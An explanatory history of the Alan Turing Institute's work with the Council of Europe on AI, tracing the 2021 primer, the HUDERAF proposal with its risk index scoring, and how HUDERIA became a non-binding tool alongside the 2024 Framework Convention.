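# The Alan Turing Institute and the Council of Europe's work on AI: from the 2021 primer to HUDERIA

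## The committee, the institute and the 2021 primer (2019 to spring 2021)

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Between 2020 and 2026 its AI committees worked with researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, on ways to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law as governments and companies took up AI. The researchers wrote a primer for lay readers in 2021 and, later that year, a long proposal for assessing AI systems. Part of that proposal became HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing risks and impacts that the Council adopted in 2024, the same year as its treaty on AI.

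The Council dates from 1949. Its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, came into force in 1953 and binds every member state. People who believe a state has breached their rights can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights. The Council also writes treaties on narrower subjects, including data protection, cybercrime and biomedicine.

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), which CAHAI produced, attributes this work to concerns about discrimination, surveillance, weakened human agency, distorted information and interference in elections. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 47 member states,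 including Russia, which had not yet left; six observer states, including the United States and Japan; 26 internet companies; and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations.

A CAHAI subgroup, the Policy Development Group, worked on the study. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights organisation, reported that its co-founder had taken part in the writing for four months. CAHAI adopted the study at an online meeting held from 15 to 17 December 2020 and attended by more than 200 people (Council of Europe, *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*).

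CAHAI found "no legal vacuum", since existing human rights law applies to AI, but it also found gaps and no international treaty written for AI. It expected the solution to combine one binding treaty of general principles, not too prescriptive, with binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors. A public consultation was to follow in 2021, and the primer was meant to help people take part.

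### The Turing team and its place in the committee

The institute had opened its Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help governments use data science and AI responsibly. Six of its researchers wrote the primer: David Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Josh Cowls, Mike Katell and Morgan Briggs. The primer, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (2021), aims to explain the study to "a general, non-technical audience".

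It is unclear who first proposed the primer. The Council of Europe's catalogue describes it as the institute's product, made to support the study, while the Alan Turing Institute's *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, an entry in an online research archive, calls it a co-production with the Council. The origin of the proposal that followed is better documented, because the CAHAI secretariat told the Policy Development Group that it had requested that document. The primer's acknowledgements credit a grant from the Economic and Social Research Council, a UK public funder, and the public funds behind the authors' programme. They mention no payment from the Council of Europe, but they do not rule one out, because they say these sources supported the research only "in part".

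A Council of Europe meeting report identifies Leslie as a United Kingdom member of the CAHAI Bureau, the small elected group that steers the committee's business. His biography for SXSW London dates that service to 2021 and 2022, after which he became specialist adviser to the successor committee. He was not on the Policy Development Group. The UK seat there belonged to an official of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, according to the Council of Europe's *Nominations Received for the Working Group* (2021), a membership list from October of that year. It is uncertain whether Leslie joined the Bureau before or after finishing the primer. Either way, the primer is best read as a companion to the study from people close to the process, rather than an outside review.

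### From machine learning to human rights

Leslie and colleagues begin by explaining machine learning, which they describe as finding patterns in data by repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters. In supervised learning, the data are labelled. For example, a model trained on emails marked "spam" or "not spam" can sort new ones by the words they contain. Unsupervised learning groups unlabelled items by similarity. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, often in a simulation, and receives rewards or penalties. This is one way to train a self-driving car.

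They then divide the life of an AI system into twelve stages under three headings, with one example running through all of them, a team that wants to predict crop yields:

- **Design** covers planning the project, formulating the problem, obtaining data and analysing it. The team asks a government agency and farming co-operatives for data, which requires legal agreements.
- **Development** covers cleaning the data, choosing and training a model, testing it and reporting the results. The team finds soil acidity stored partly as numbers and partly as text. It chooses linear regression, a simple technique, because it wants to be able to explain the results.
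- **Deployment** covers putting the model to use, training its users, monitoring it, and updating or retiring it. A standards agency releases a new measure of water quality, and the team has to revise the model.

The example illustrates that choices with ethical or legal consequences come up at every stage, including before anyone has written code and after the system is running, so a single check at launch would miss most of them.

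This tutorial is the team's own addition and is narrower than the study it introduces. CAHAI wanted a technologically neutral notion of AI that included both rule-based systems and machine learning, but the primer covers only machine learning. It also predates ChatGPT and does not explain the language models behind today's chatbots.

The chapter on rights argues that human rights, democracy and the rule of law should be treated together. Democracy depends on citizens having equal standing to take part in public decisions. To take part, they need freedom of thought, speech and assembly, protection from discrimination, and enough education, health and security. These rights are worth little without independent courts to enforce them. Damage to one of the three therefore harms the others. In one of the primer's examples, live facial recognition at a demonstration intrudes on the privacy of the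 people filmed and may also keep others from coming.

### Nine principles, and one of them worked through

The primer centres on nine principles that Leslie and colleagues took from the study. Each comes with rights for individuals and obligations for states. The table lists one right and one obligation for each principle.

| Principle | A right attached to it | An obligation on states |
|---|---|---|
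| Human dignity | To refuse to interact with an AI system where this could harm dignity | Reserve for humans the tasks that would violate dignity if machines did them |
| Human freedom and autonomy | To contest an AI-informed decision and have a person review it | Require human oversight suited to the risks of the setting |
| Prevention of harm | To physical and mental integrity | Ensure that systems meet safety, security and robustness requirements |
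| Non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity | To equal treatment, including where several grounds of discrimination combine | Ensure independent audits for discriminatory effects before deployment |
| Transparency and explainability | To a meaningful explanation of a system that affects one's life | Require developers and deployers to make systems traceable |
| Data protection and privacy | To the protections of Convention 108+, the Council's updated data protection treaty | Protect people from AI-driven mass surveillance |
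| Accountability and responsibility | To an effective remedy | Ensure that public authorities can audit private systems |
| Democracy | To free and fair elections, without deception or manipulation | Counter the use of AI for unlawful interference in elections |
| Rule of law | To a fair trial, with the chance to challenge AI-informed decisions | Keep judicial decisions under meaningful human oversight |

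The principle of transparency, for example, is that people should know when a service uses AI and should receive meaningful information about the reasons for its outputs. If a welfare office refuses someone a benefit on the advice of an AI system, the claimant has a right to learn promptly that AI informed the decision. The claimant also has a right to an explanation of how the system works, what it optimises for, what kind of data it uses and how it affects their interests, in terms they can use to defend themselves. This is possible only if someone has kept the information, so the state has to impose traceability requirements on whoever builds and runs the system. It also has to publish how AI systems in public services work. These obligations fall on the state because Council of Europe treaties bind states and reach companies only through national law.

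The Feasibility Study sets out the same chain in more detail. It adds a separate duty to document data sets, labelling and algorithms. It acknowledges that a particular output cannot always be explained, and in that case calls for auditors to be able to examine the system instead. It also allows legal exceptions to the right to be informed, such as for national security. The primer presents a simpler and more absolute right than the one CAHAI had described.

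The primer made other cuts to the study's list, some of them substantial. CAHAI had called AI-driven mass surveillance incompatible with the Council's standards and had raised the possibility of a ban or moratorium. The primer's table lists only a duty to protect people from it, although an earlier chapter recommends that governments consider prohibitions where precaution is not enough. The team also left out the study's suggestions that states promote beneficial uses, such as AI to counter existing discrimination or fight corruption, and its discussion of liability for damage. The cuts show no sign of a consistent slant and seem to result from condensing a dense 56-page study into a short guide.

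### Gaps in the law and ways to fill them

The summary is stronger than the original in one place. CAHAI said the law had gaps but was not a vacuum, while Leslie and colleagues report the study as concluding that current rules are inadequate and that a new legal framework is needed. The gaps they list do match the study's. Most relevant laws predate the wide use of AI, and no law adequately secures human oversight or explainability. Existing remedies protect individuals better than they protect elections or institutions. Voluntary codes depend on the goodwill of the organisations that adopt them, and developers cannot be sure what the law requires.

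The Feasibility Study gives more concrete examples. An online shop might charge users of a certain web browser more because an AI system has linked that browser to a willingness to pay. Discrimination law does not cover this, since a browser is not a protected characteristic. Data protection law gives some protection against decisions made "solely" by a machine, but that protection may be lost if an official glances at the output under time pressure.

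Both documents go through the same legal options, and each has a cost:

- **A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights** would be the strongest statement of commitment. It would bind only the states that ratified it, could not hold detailed requirements, and would add to the load of an already overburdened court.
- **Amending an existing treaty**, such as Convention 108+ or the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, would make use of monitoring arrangements that already exist. Those treaties cover only part of the problem.
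- **A new convention** could give people concrete rights and create a level playing field across borders. Rigid rules might hold back useful applications or put states off joining.
- **A framework convention** would set broad principles and leave states to decide how to carry them out, with room for more detailed protocols later. Individuals could not normally rely on it until their own state had legislated.
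- **Non-binding instruments**, such as recommendations, guidance and certification, are quick to adopt and easy to revise. They cannot replace states' duty to protect human rights.

States outside the Council could join a new treaty, as some had joined earlier ones. By CAHAI's count, Convention 108 had 55 parties and the Budapest Convention 64, while the Council had 47 member states. The primer does not recommend a particular option, though it describes some combination of binding and non-binding rules as likely. The Council later chose a framework convention.

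It is hard to say how many people used the primer. No published evaluation or sustained criticism of it has come to light, and the Alan Turing Institute's list of the programme's impacts includes the adoption of HUDERIA but not the primer. The warmest praise is in the primer's own foreword, where Lord Tim Clement-Jones calls it "a model of clarity". By October 2021 he was an independent expert on the Policy Development Group. Replies to the consultation are also weak evidence. Richard Wingfield, who wrote Global Partners Digital's reply, *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), also appears on the group's membership list.

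### Due diligence, impact assessment and severity

The practical tools in the primer's last main chapter include human rights due diligence, which shaped everything the team did next. It is an organisation's continuing work to find out whether it is harming people's rights and to act on what it finds. The idea comes from the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Feasibility Study sets out four steps: assess actual and potential impacts, act on the findings, track whether the response works, and communicate what the organisation has done. A human rights impact assessment is the investigative part of this process, and does not amount to due diligence unless action follows. It should consider the whole range of rights, social and economic as well as civil and political, and assessors should revisit it as the system changes.

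Leslie and colleagues cover all this in one paragraph. They omit the four steps and CAHAI's warning that companies might use compliance mechanisms to shield themselves from liability. They also widen the subject from rights to matters such as well-being, inequality and environmental sustainability. They expand the study's passing reference to an "AI assurance ecosystem" into an argument that assessment should not only show compliance but also help a project team reflect on its own choices and give users and the public grounds for confidence. Both texts raise the possibility of a common Council of Europe model for assessing AI's impact, which CAHAI specifies should cover democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, and this opened the way for the 2021 proposal.

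Under the Guiding Principles, assessors decide which harms matter most by their severity, which has three components. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope is how many people it reaches and, in the later methods, also how long it lasts. Reversibility is how far anyone can restore the victims to where they were. A faulty system that underpays 100,000 benefit claimants by a small sum for one month does harm of wide scope but modest scale, and repayment largely undoes it. A false match that puts one innocent person in prison has the narrowest scope, but the harm is grave and nobody can give back the lost years. With AI, scope can grow quickly even when a system is accurate, since an error rate of one in a thousand produces 5,000 errors across five million people.

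Ordinary risk management often multiplies probability by impact, which can rank a trivial harm above a severe one. An even chance of a harm rated 1 scores 0.5, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm rated 100 scores only 0.1. The Guiding Principles instead state that an organisation that cannot deal with everything at once should begin with the most severe harms. CAHAI did not settle how to combine likelihood and severity. Its study lists likelihood, extent, geographical reach, duration and reversibility as factors that can guide states, but gives them no weights. It also lists factors specific to AI, such as opacity and the level of automation. The primer omits the list and says only that regulators should consider the context, the people affected and the potential impact.

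## The 2021 proposal for assessing AI systems

After the Feasibility Study, CAHAI's Policy Development Group set out to design a common model for assessing the impact of AI systems. A sub-group finished a first draft, the Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), on 11 March 2021. Its members called the tool HRDRA. They doubted that the Council needed a completely new model, since guidance on combining existing assessments might be enough, and they planned to start with private companies. They also asked whether an AI system's benefits could offset its harms, and leaned towards weighing the two together.

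By 21 May, the date of the Council of Europe's second draft (2021), the group had changed its mind on much of this. It renamed the tool HRDRIA, extended it to public bodies and decided that the assessment would not weigh benefits against risks. Assessors would identify the risks to people's rights, and the authorities would decide afterwards whether the benefits justified them. If a government went ahead with a system that restricted rights, the restriction would still have to be proportionate and necessary in a democratic society. The May text is not entirely consistent about weighing benefits, since it keeps a passage from March about a fuller approach that "should" balance value against harm, with "should" softened to "could".

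Democracy and the rule of law were harder to assess than individual rights, because neither is just a set of rules. The group therefore used particular rights as proxies, treating damage to freedom of assembly, for example, as a sign of damage to democracy. The group admitted that small violations of individual rights might correspond to a major threat to institutions, and proxies are likely to work worst in such cases. For example, thousands of political messages, each aimed at a narrow group of voters, can leave the public without a shared debate even if each message does little to any one voter.

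The Turing team worked from a revised version of the May draft, in which it found four demands:

1. Combine human rights due diligence with existing methods for assessing algorithms and making AI trustworthy.
2. Follow the precautionary principle, and identify uses that call for pre-emptive measures because nobody can mitigate their high risks.
3. Keep the effort of assessment in proportion to the risk.
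4. Grade the likelihood and extent of risks, taking into account the system's context, purpose and technology, the organisations involved, the stage of development and the views of people it might affect.

The group also suggested four steps, in which assessors would identify the relevant rights, assess the impact on them, check whether governance arrangements could deal with the risks, and keep monitoring the system as circumstances changed.

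In September 2021 the team submitted its proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). It sets out a process in four parts: an opening questionnaire, stakeholder engagement, an impact assessment and an assurance case. Five of the primer's six authors worked on it, along with Cami Rincon. They wrote it as a user's manual of more than 300 pages, with forms that the Council could turn into a single digital platform. They called the whole framework HUDERAF and used the name HUDERIA only for the impact assessment. They expected the framework to help organisations comply with a binding treaty, and left the policy decisions to CAHAI.

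### The opening questionnaire

A project team begins by writing a summary of the system, its purpose and its data. The summary also covers who might be affected, which rights are relevant and who is responsible for what. At this point the team relies on its own documents and desk research.

The project team then fills in the Preliminary Context-Based Risk Analysis (PCRA). Its first section has more than sixty questions about risk factors, which Leslie and colleagues define as conditions associated with a higher chance of harm that don't necessarily cause it. Circumstantial risk factors come from outside the project, and the team has little control over them. For example, a system with an essential role in healthcare carries one regardless of who builds it. Modifiable risk factors come from the team's own practices, such as using a technique that nobody has validated for a similar purpose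 in the same sector. The team could test that technique further or choose another.

Answers can raise three kinds of flag:

- **Prohibitive** flags mean that the team should stop. One appears if the team has not established that the system is lawful, and another if the system is on the EU's list of prohibited uses, which was then part of a draft law.
- **Major** flags mark significant risks that the team can reduce to a tolerable level. An example is a sector with vulnerable groups whom the system may affect disproportionately.
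- **Moderate** flags mark risks that the team can reduce to a broadly acceptable level.

A team that answers "unsure" must find the answer, with help from experts and stakeholders where appropriate, before taking the project further. The team can still continue with the questionnaire after a prohibitive flag.

Some of the flags are debatable. Working in a historically highly regulated sector counts as a moderate risk factor, and so does a legal duty to carry out another kind of impact assessment, but regulation might just as well lower the chance of harm. The proposal's definition allows for this, because a risk factor only has to be correlated with harm, but a team could reasonably question being flagged because it is regulated.

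Simple if-then rules turn the questionnaire answers into a report that sets priorities for the rest of the process. For example, if a team answers yes to the question about vulnerable groups, the report lists a major circumstantial risk factor and includes an instruction to focus on fairness and non-discrimination in the impact assessment. Fairness also becomes one of the goals for the assurance case.

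### The risk index number

In the second section, the team rates how likely the system is to cause particular harms, such as discrimination, humiliation or loss of freedom. The authors give the number of harms as forty in one place and twenty in another. Each harm that might apply receives a risk index number (RIN):

RIN = gravity + people affected + likelihood

The first two terms together make up the authors' preliminary measure of severity.

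| Component | Scores |
|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 for minor or moderate harm; 2 for serious harm, such as temporary damage to dignity or autonomy; 3 for critical harm, where the damage is significant and lasting; 4 for catastrophic harm, such as death, irreversible injury or loss of liberty |
| People affected | 0.5 for up to 10,000; 1 for 10,001 to 100,000; 1.5 for 100,001 to 1 million; 2 for more than 1 million |
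| Likelihood | 1 for unlikely; 2 for possible; 3 for likely; 4 for very likely |

The total lies between 2.5 and 10. A score up to 5 is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

The proposal's sample report concerns a system affecting between 10,001 and 100,000 people. One possible harm is the loss of life or of physical, psychological or moral integrity. It scores 4 for gravity, 1 for the number of people affected and 2 for likelihood, because the team considers it possible. The total is a risk index number (RIN) of 7, which is high. Discrimination scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, which is moderate, and humiliation scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is low.

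The highest score then sets the general recommendations for the project. If it is high or very high, the team should apply full diligence in managing risks and involve affected people closely, for example as partners or decision-makers. The most important boundary is therefore the one between moderate and high. Below it, a team that has consulted experts and stakeholders may be able to take a more targeted approach. For an individual harm with a very high score, the team must also ask whether the risk is unacceptable.

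Very large projects get further recommendations. If a system could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or longer, and the team rates any of the harms as at least possible, the team should set up an oversight board that represents the affected communities and carry out a complete human rights impact assessment of its wider activities.

Leslie and colleagues add severity and likelihood rather than multiply them because they regard the scales as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the underlying quantity. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. The bands for people affected are logarithmic, since each limit is ten times the previous one. However, a tenfold increase in people adds only 0.5, while one step of gravity or likelihood adds 1. Moving from "possible" to "likely" therefore counts as much as a hundredfold increase in the number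 of people. Leslie and colleagues intended to give the number of people less weight. They define the likelihood levels only in words, so readers cannot check whether those steps are logarithmic too.

A team filling in the form at the planning stage knows very little, so it assumes the worst case when it assesses the gravity of each harm. This follows the precautionary principle, under which people should put health and safety first when they have reasonable grounds for concern but do not yet know enough. The team reconsiders the actual gravity later, with the people concerned.

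The team also waits until the impact assessment step to assess reversibility, the remaining component of severity. By then they should know more about the setting, and people who might suffer the harm can help judge whether it could be put right. The earlier score already partly reflects reversibility, because the gravity levels distinguish temporary, lasting and irreversible damage.

### Problems with the score

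The proposal's explanation contradicts its own table. It says that a serious, likely harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people produces a "high risk" output, but the sum is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. For such a harm to score 6.5, the system would have to affect more than 100,000 people. The intended example may have been a critical harm, which does score 6.5. The error matters because the recommended effort changes at the boundary between moderate and high risk, and because the proposal uses the example to show that borderline cases err on the side of caution. The matrix of scores also lacks a column for a severity of 2, the value for a minor harm from a system affecting between 10,001 and 100,000 people.

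A deeper problem is that gravity and likelihood count equally. Leslie and colleagues say that they give severity extra weight, in line with the UN Guiding Principles, but the extra weight comes entirely from the number of people affected. For a system affecting up to 10,000 people, an unlikely catastrophe scores 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, and a very likely minor harm scores 1 + 0.5 + 4 = 5.5. A method that puts the most severe harms first ought to score the catastrophe higher. As a partial safeguard, when an unlikely harm comes out as moderate or high, the team has to confirm with experts and stakeholders that the likelihood is low.

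The number of people affected cannot help rank harms either. A single question asks how many people the whole system would affect if it grew as planned, so every harm in a report gets the same figure. A system used on two million people might inconvenience most of them and lead to the wrongful arrest of ten, but both harms would receive a 2 for people affected. This raises the scores of large systems, which is useful for deciding how much effort a project needs, but the figure is a poor measure of any particular harm's scope.

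There are also general objections to scores of this kind. Gravity and likelihood are ordinal scales: they put things in order without showing how far apart they are. Catastrophic harm is worse than critical harm, but nothing establishes that the gap equals the one between critical and serious. Adding the numbers treats the gaps as equal. Very different risks can end up with the same score, and two careful teams can rate the same risk differently. The authors cite several critics, including Louis Anthony Cox, whose 2008 paper has the title *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

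They replied that they had taken these concerns into account and stress-tested the distribution of scores, and that the result was provisional. They called the search for a metric "a thorny endeavour" and asked CAHAI's members to look closely at this part. As an alternative, they suggested combining the risk factors from the first section.

The reply is fairly convincing about the ranking of harms, since the team later reassesses severity in discussion and gives likelihood a secondary role at most. It is less convincing about participation. The score influences how much say affected people have in that discussion, so a team that underrates a harm may hear less from the people best placed to correct it. The proposal limits this danger by calling for consultation even when scores are low. Even a team that finds no potential harms should still consult rights-holders and relevant organisations,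 such as human rights groups.

### Involving the people affected

Stakeholder engagement starts with an analysis of who has most at stake and who has least influence. In the next step, called positionality reflection, team members consider how their backgrounds and circumstances compare with those of the people the system will affect. They discuss whose views are missing and whether their position could lead them to favour one option over another when they assess risks. For example, a team of young, healthy engineers designing a service for disabled pensioners might realise that it does not know how its users would appeal against a decision.

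Next the team decides how much influence to offer. Leslie and colleagues describe four levels:

- **Inform:** people receive news of decisions, for example by letter or email.
- **Consult:** they give their views on subjects the team has chosen, perhaps in a survey.
- **Partner:** they share in setting priorities and making decisions, for example through focus groups.
- **Empower:** they make decisions themselves, as in a citizens' jury of 12 to 24 people who deliberate for two to seven days.

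At least one method must match the chosen level of engagement, so a team that promises partnership cannot rely on a newsletter alone. The proposal warns against engagement that merely lends a project legitimacy. It accepts that money and time are limited and calls for the deepest engagement that is feasible. The team decides what is feasible but must document its reasons. The team then takes its analysis back to stakeholders, who can point out groups it has overlooked.

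### The impact assessment step

In the third part, called HUDERIA, the team goes over the same harms with the people who might suffer them. The questions are now open-ended. In the PCRA, one question was how likely the system was to undermine free and informed decisions. Now the team and stakeholders discuss how, if at all, it could do so. Each group of questions ends with one about other ways the system might cause harm, so people can raise problems the list left out.

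They then judge the severity of the harms by scale, scope and reversibility, and consider whether some groups would suffer more than others. They discuss the answers without combining them in a formula, and use the discussion to plan how to prevent or repair the harms, set up access to remedy for people whose rights the system violates, and agree when to repeat the assessment.

Much of the advice on running the process comes from the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Teams should hold meetings when women are not at work and young people are not at school. They should explain the technology first and return for comments once people have had time to discuss it. Participants may need independent legal or technical advice. Teams should also publish their findings as fully as possible and justify anything they withhold on the grounds of risk to participants.

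### The assurance case

The fourth part is an assurance case (HUDERAC), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets goals such as safety, sustainability, accountability and fairness. The team breaks each goal down into properties that the project or system should have, acts to secure those properties and collects evidence that it has done so. The team's claims about these properties link the evidence to the goals.

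Suppose a team is building a system to screen benefit claims. Under the goal of fairness, the team might choose non-discrimination as a property, claim that the system wrongly rejects men and women at similar rates, and give its test results as evidence. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then challenge a specific step in the argument, perhaps by showing that the test data contained few women over 60.

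The assurance case takes its goals partly from the earlier PCRA report and impact assessment, and the project team updates it as the project moves from design to deployment. It also gives stakeholders an account of what the team did about the risks they raised. But the team builds the case for its own system, so the case's value to outsiders depends on whether they can see the evidence and do anything about a weak argument.

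### An outside view of the same tool

Two non-profit organisations focused on this question of outside control. Data & Society studies the social effects of technology, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law works on civic freedoms. Their joint paper, *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, is undated but cites material from October 2021. They addressed it to CAHAI and the Committee of Ministers and did not discuss the Turing proposal. According to the paper, 81% of respondents to CAHAI's consultation chose impact assessments as a mechanism for governing AI, compared with 70% for audits and 51% for certification.

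The two organisations feared that the assessments would become a performance. A company could produce a document, change nothing and use the document to defend its system. They argued that accountability requires a "forum", a body outside the company that can question it, judge its answers and impose consequences. They therefore recommended that:

- the law should require assessments and specify what triggers them
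- developers should submit them to an independent public body with the power to approve a product or ask for changes
- the results should go into public registers, with paper copies in libraries
- marginalised groups should have real decision-making power, such as votes or a veto
- affected people and civil society organisations should be able to challenge the findings.

The Turing proposal, by Leslie and colleagues, overlaps a good deal with that of Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Both call for assessment throughout a system's life, attention to vulnerable groups and a precautionary view of uncertain harms. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law went further on severity, saying that rights-holders or their representatives should determine it. In the Turing proposal, the project team makes a first estimate alone and then works out the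 severity with rights-holders.

The main difference is who makes the final decision. The Turing team offered a thorough method for organisations that want to examine themselves honestly, with records that an outsider could inspect. It required an oversight board only for the largest projects and let teams choose whether to use its highest level of engagement. The two organisations were more concerned with organisations that would rather not examine themselves. Their different tasks partly explain this, since the Policy Development Group had asked for a usable method and CAHAI still had to decide what to make compulsory. Even so, a method that relies this heavily on the team's own judgement needs some outside check, and the proposal left most of that to future law.

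The two organisations also questioned screening systems before assessing them. They accepted that the number of AI systems might make this necessary, but asked how anyone could know a system's risks to human rights before assessing it. The same question applies to the PCRA, which a team first completes from desk research. The Turing team proposed to keep revising the early results as stakeholders joined in. That helps if the first answers lead to enough engagement to reveal the mistakes in them.

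Finally, they wanted the Council to test methods in different sectors and pay for research into whether assessments changed what developers did. Such trials would have revealed more about a scoring system whose authors said it broke into "unexplored territory" than further adjustments to its formula.

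## What the Council of Europe kept, changed and dropped (2022 to 2024)

CAHAI adopted its final recommendations at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021, about three months after the Turing team submitted its proposal. In *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), the committee called for a binding treaty and a non-binding model for assessing AI systems. It used the name HUDERIA for the whole assessment. The assessment's steps were much the same as the four the Policy Development Group had suggested. The paper has none of the Turing team's flags, scores or assurance cases.

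CAHAI wanted every AI system to go through a short initial review, with a full assessment only where there were clear and objective signs of risk. It wanted stakeholders to take part, with a larger role where the harm could be severe or widespread. Like the Policy Development Group, it ruled out weighing benefits against risks within the assessment.

CAHAI said that the model "need not necessarily form a constituent part" of the treaty. But it wanted the treaty to provide a way to classify systems by risk, with categories such as low, high and unacceptable, and suggested including some of the criteria in the text. States would then have had a binding duty to classify systems by risk, and a voluntary model to help them assess the risky ones.

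### Into the treaty and out again

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over from CAHAI on 1 January 2022. Its members were the Council's member states, and countries such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel joined as observers. According to *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* (Hernández Ramos, 2025), 64 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part. Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish constitutional lawyer, became the committee's chair in September 2024. The committee's terms of reference, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, allowed for a general binding treaty and for further binding or non-binding instruments on particular sectors, so the committee could make HUDERIA binding or non-binding.

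The CAI's Secretariat, the Council staff who serve the committee, first planned to put the method in an appendix to the treaty, because an appendix would be easier to revise as the technology changed. In the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (17 May 2022), the Secretariat wrote that the method could "to a large extent" rest on the work of CAHAI's subgroup and on the Turing proposal. The treaty would require states to supervise how organisations applied the method and to train the people who used it. The aim was "a uniform approach" to identifying and assessing risk.

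The outline renamed the PCRA the context-based risk analysis (COBRA) and made this first part a threshold test, with questions drawn partly from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. A system that did not appear likely to pose significant risks would need no further assessment. Other systems would go on to stakeholder engagement, an impact assessment, a mitigation plan and repeated review, but not an assurance case, which had already been dropped.

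The first draft of the treaty, known as the Zero Draft, came out at the end of June 2022. Its Article 11 would have required states to adopt a method for assessing AI risks and would have put the HUDERIA model in an appendix.

A confidential Council of Europe draft of the method describes the plan in more detail. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch published it in January 2023, along with other negotiating papers, in an article titled *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The draft has no date, but it still places the method in an annex to the treaty, so the Secretariat probably wrote it before the plan changed in late November 2022.

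Under this draft, a system could pose a significant risk if it met two conditions. It had to operate in a listed sector, and its output had to inform laws or policies, inform or take decisions affecting people's rights, or influence such decisions by replacing human judgement. A program that advises a parole board would qualify. The listed sectors ranged from policing and elections to agriculture and car manufacturing, so the second condition would have excluded more systems than the first.

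The Secretariat had also removed the Turing team's formula. Under the draft, states had to consider the scale, scope and likelihood of each harm, the three components of the risk index number (RIN), but could decide how to combine them. The Secretariat dropped the numerical score while the method was still meant to be part of a treaty, so the later change in legal status cannot explain its removal.

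That change began with the CAI's Bureau, which discussed the method at length on 4 November 2022. On 28 November the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, circulated the Council of Europe's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (2022). Schneider suggested three tiers:

1. a general duty in the treaty to carry out assessments, with certain defined steps
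2. a separate, non-binding methodology to guide states
3. a non-binding practical model to help people apply the methodology.

The committee endorsed the separate, non-binding form at its meeting of 11 to 13 January 2023, after Leslie and the Secretariat presented the draft. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that this decision left open what the treaty would require on risk. Delegates postponed choosing between two kinds of non-binding text. One was a formal recommendation from the Committee of Ministers, which would have political force only for member states. The ministers would also have to approve every revision. The other was a document adopted by the CAI itself, which would have less authority but be easier to update.

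### Why the method left the treaty

Schneider's paper cites the complexity and importance of both texts as a practical reason for negotiating them separately. It sets a deadline of November 2023 for the treaty and the end of 2024 for the method. It gives no separate reason for making the method non-binding, although CAHAI had recommended this a year earlier. In making the method non-binding, the CAI returned to CAHAI's plan after a few months of trying something more ambitious.

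Delegates and companies had other worries. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) for its members, describes "extensive discussion" of whether HUDERIA belonged in the treaty. Several delegations did not know who would have to carry out the assessments or how widely they would apply. Slovakia objected that making the tool compulsory for private companies would be problematic and might reduce uptake. Industry representatives feared a conflict with the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. The report is good evidence of what people in the room were worried about. It is weaker evidence of why the chair acted, because the objections are recorded only after Schneider had made the proposal and the ICC represents businesses with an interest in the result.

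Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty must be understood in the context of its adoption. However, states negotiated the text in confidential drafting-group sessions, and their positions are not public. Civil society organisations asked to attend as silent observers, but the committee refused in January 2023. Statewatch attributed the closed format to the United States, citing a press report that it did not want countries' positions to become public. Without a public record of those positions, it is impossible to tell whether any particular state insisted on removing HUDERIA from the text.

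The committee further loosened the link between the method and the treaty in 2024. Under the January 2023 decision, the method was to be separate from the treaty "but supporting" it. By September 2024, the Secretariat and the Turing team were presenting it as one of many possible tools, and not as a guide to what the treaty means. On 28 November 2024, the CAI adopted it as "a legally non-binding sui generis tool" (one in a class of its own), according to the Council of Europe's *12th Plenary Meeting* (2024), and asked the Committee of Ministers to take note of it. The CAI had therefore chosen not to make it a formal recommendation.

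### What the treaty requires

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024. Article 16 requires each state that joins to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must take account of how severe and probable the impacts are and, where appropriate, of the views of the people concerned. They must apply repeatedly through a system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes.

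The treaty omits the risk categories that CAHAI had recommended. The Zero Draft had distinguished significant from unacceptable risks, but negotiators removed these levels. The treaty also does not ban any particular use of AI. If a state considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or some other measure.

The treaty gives states the most freedom in how they regulate private companies. States must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. They must also address the risks from other companies, but may do so through "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, considers the treaty's flexible, principles-based design a strength but expects its exemptions, including those for most private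 activity, to limit its effect.

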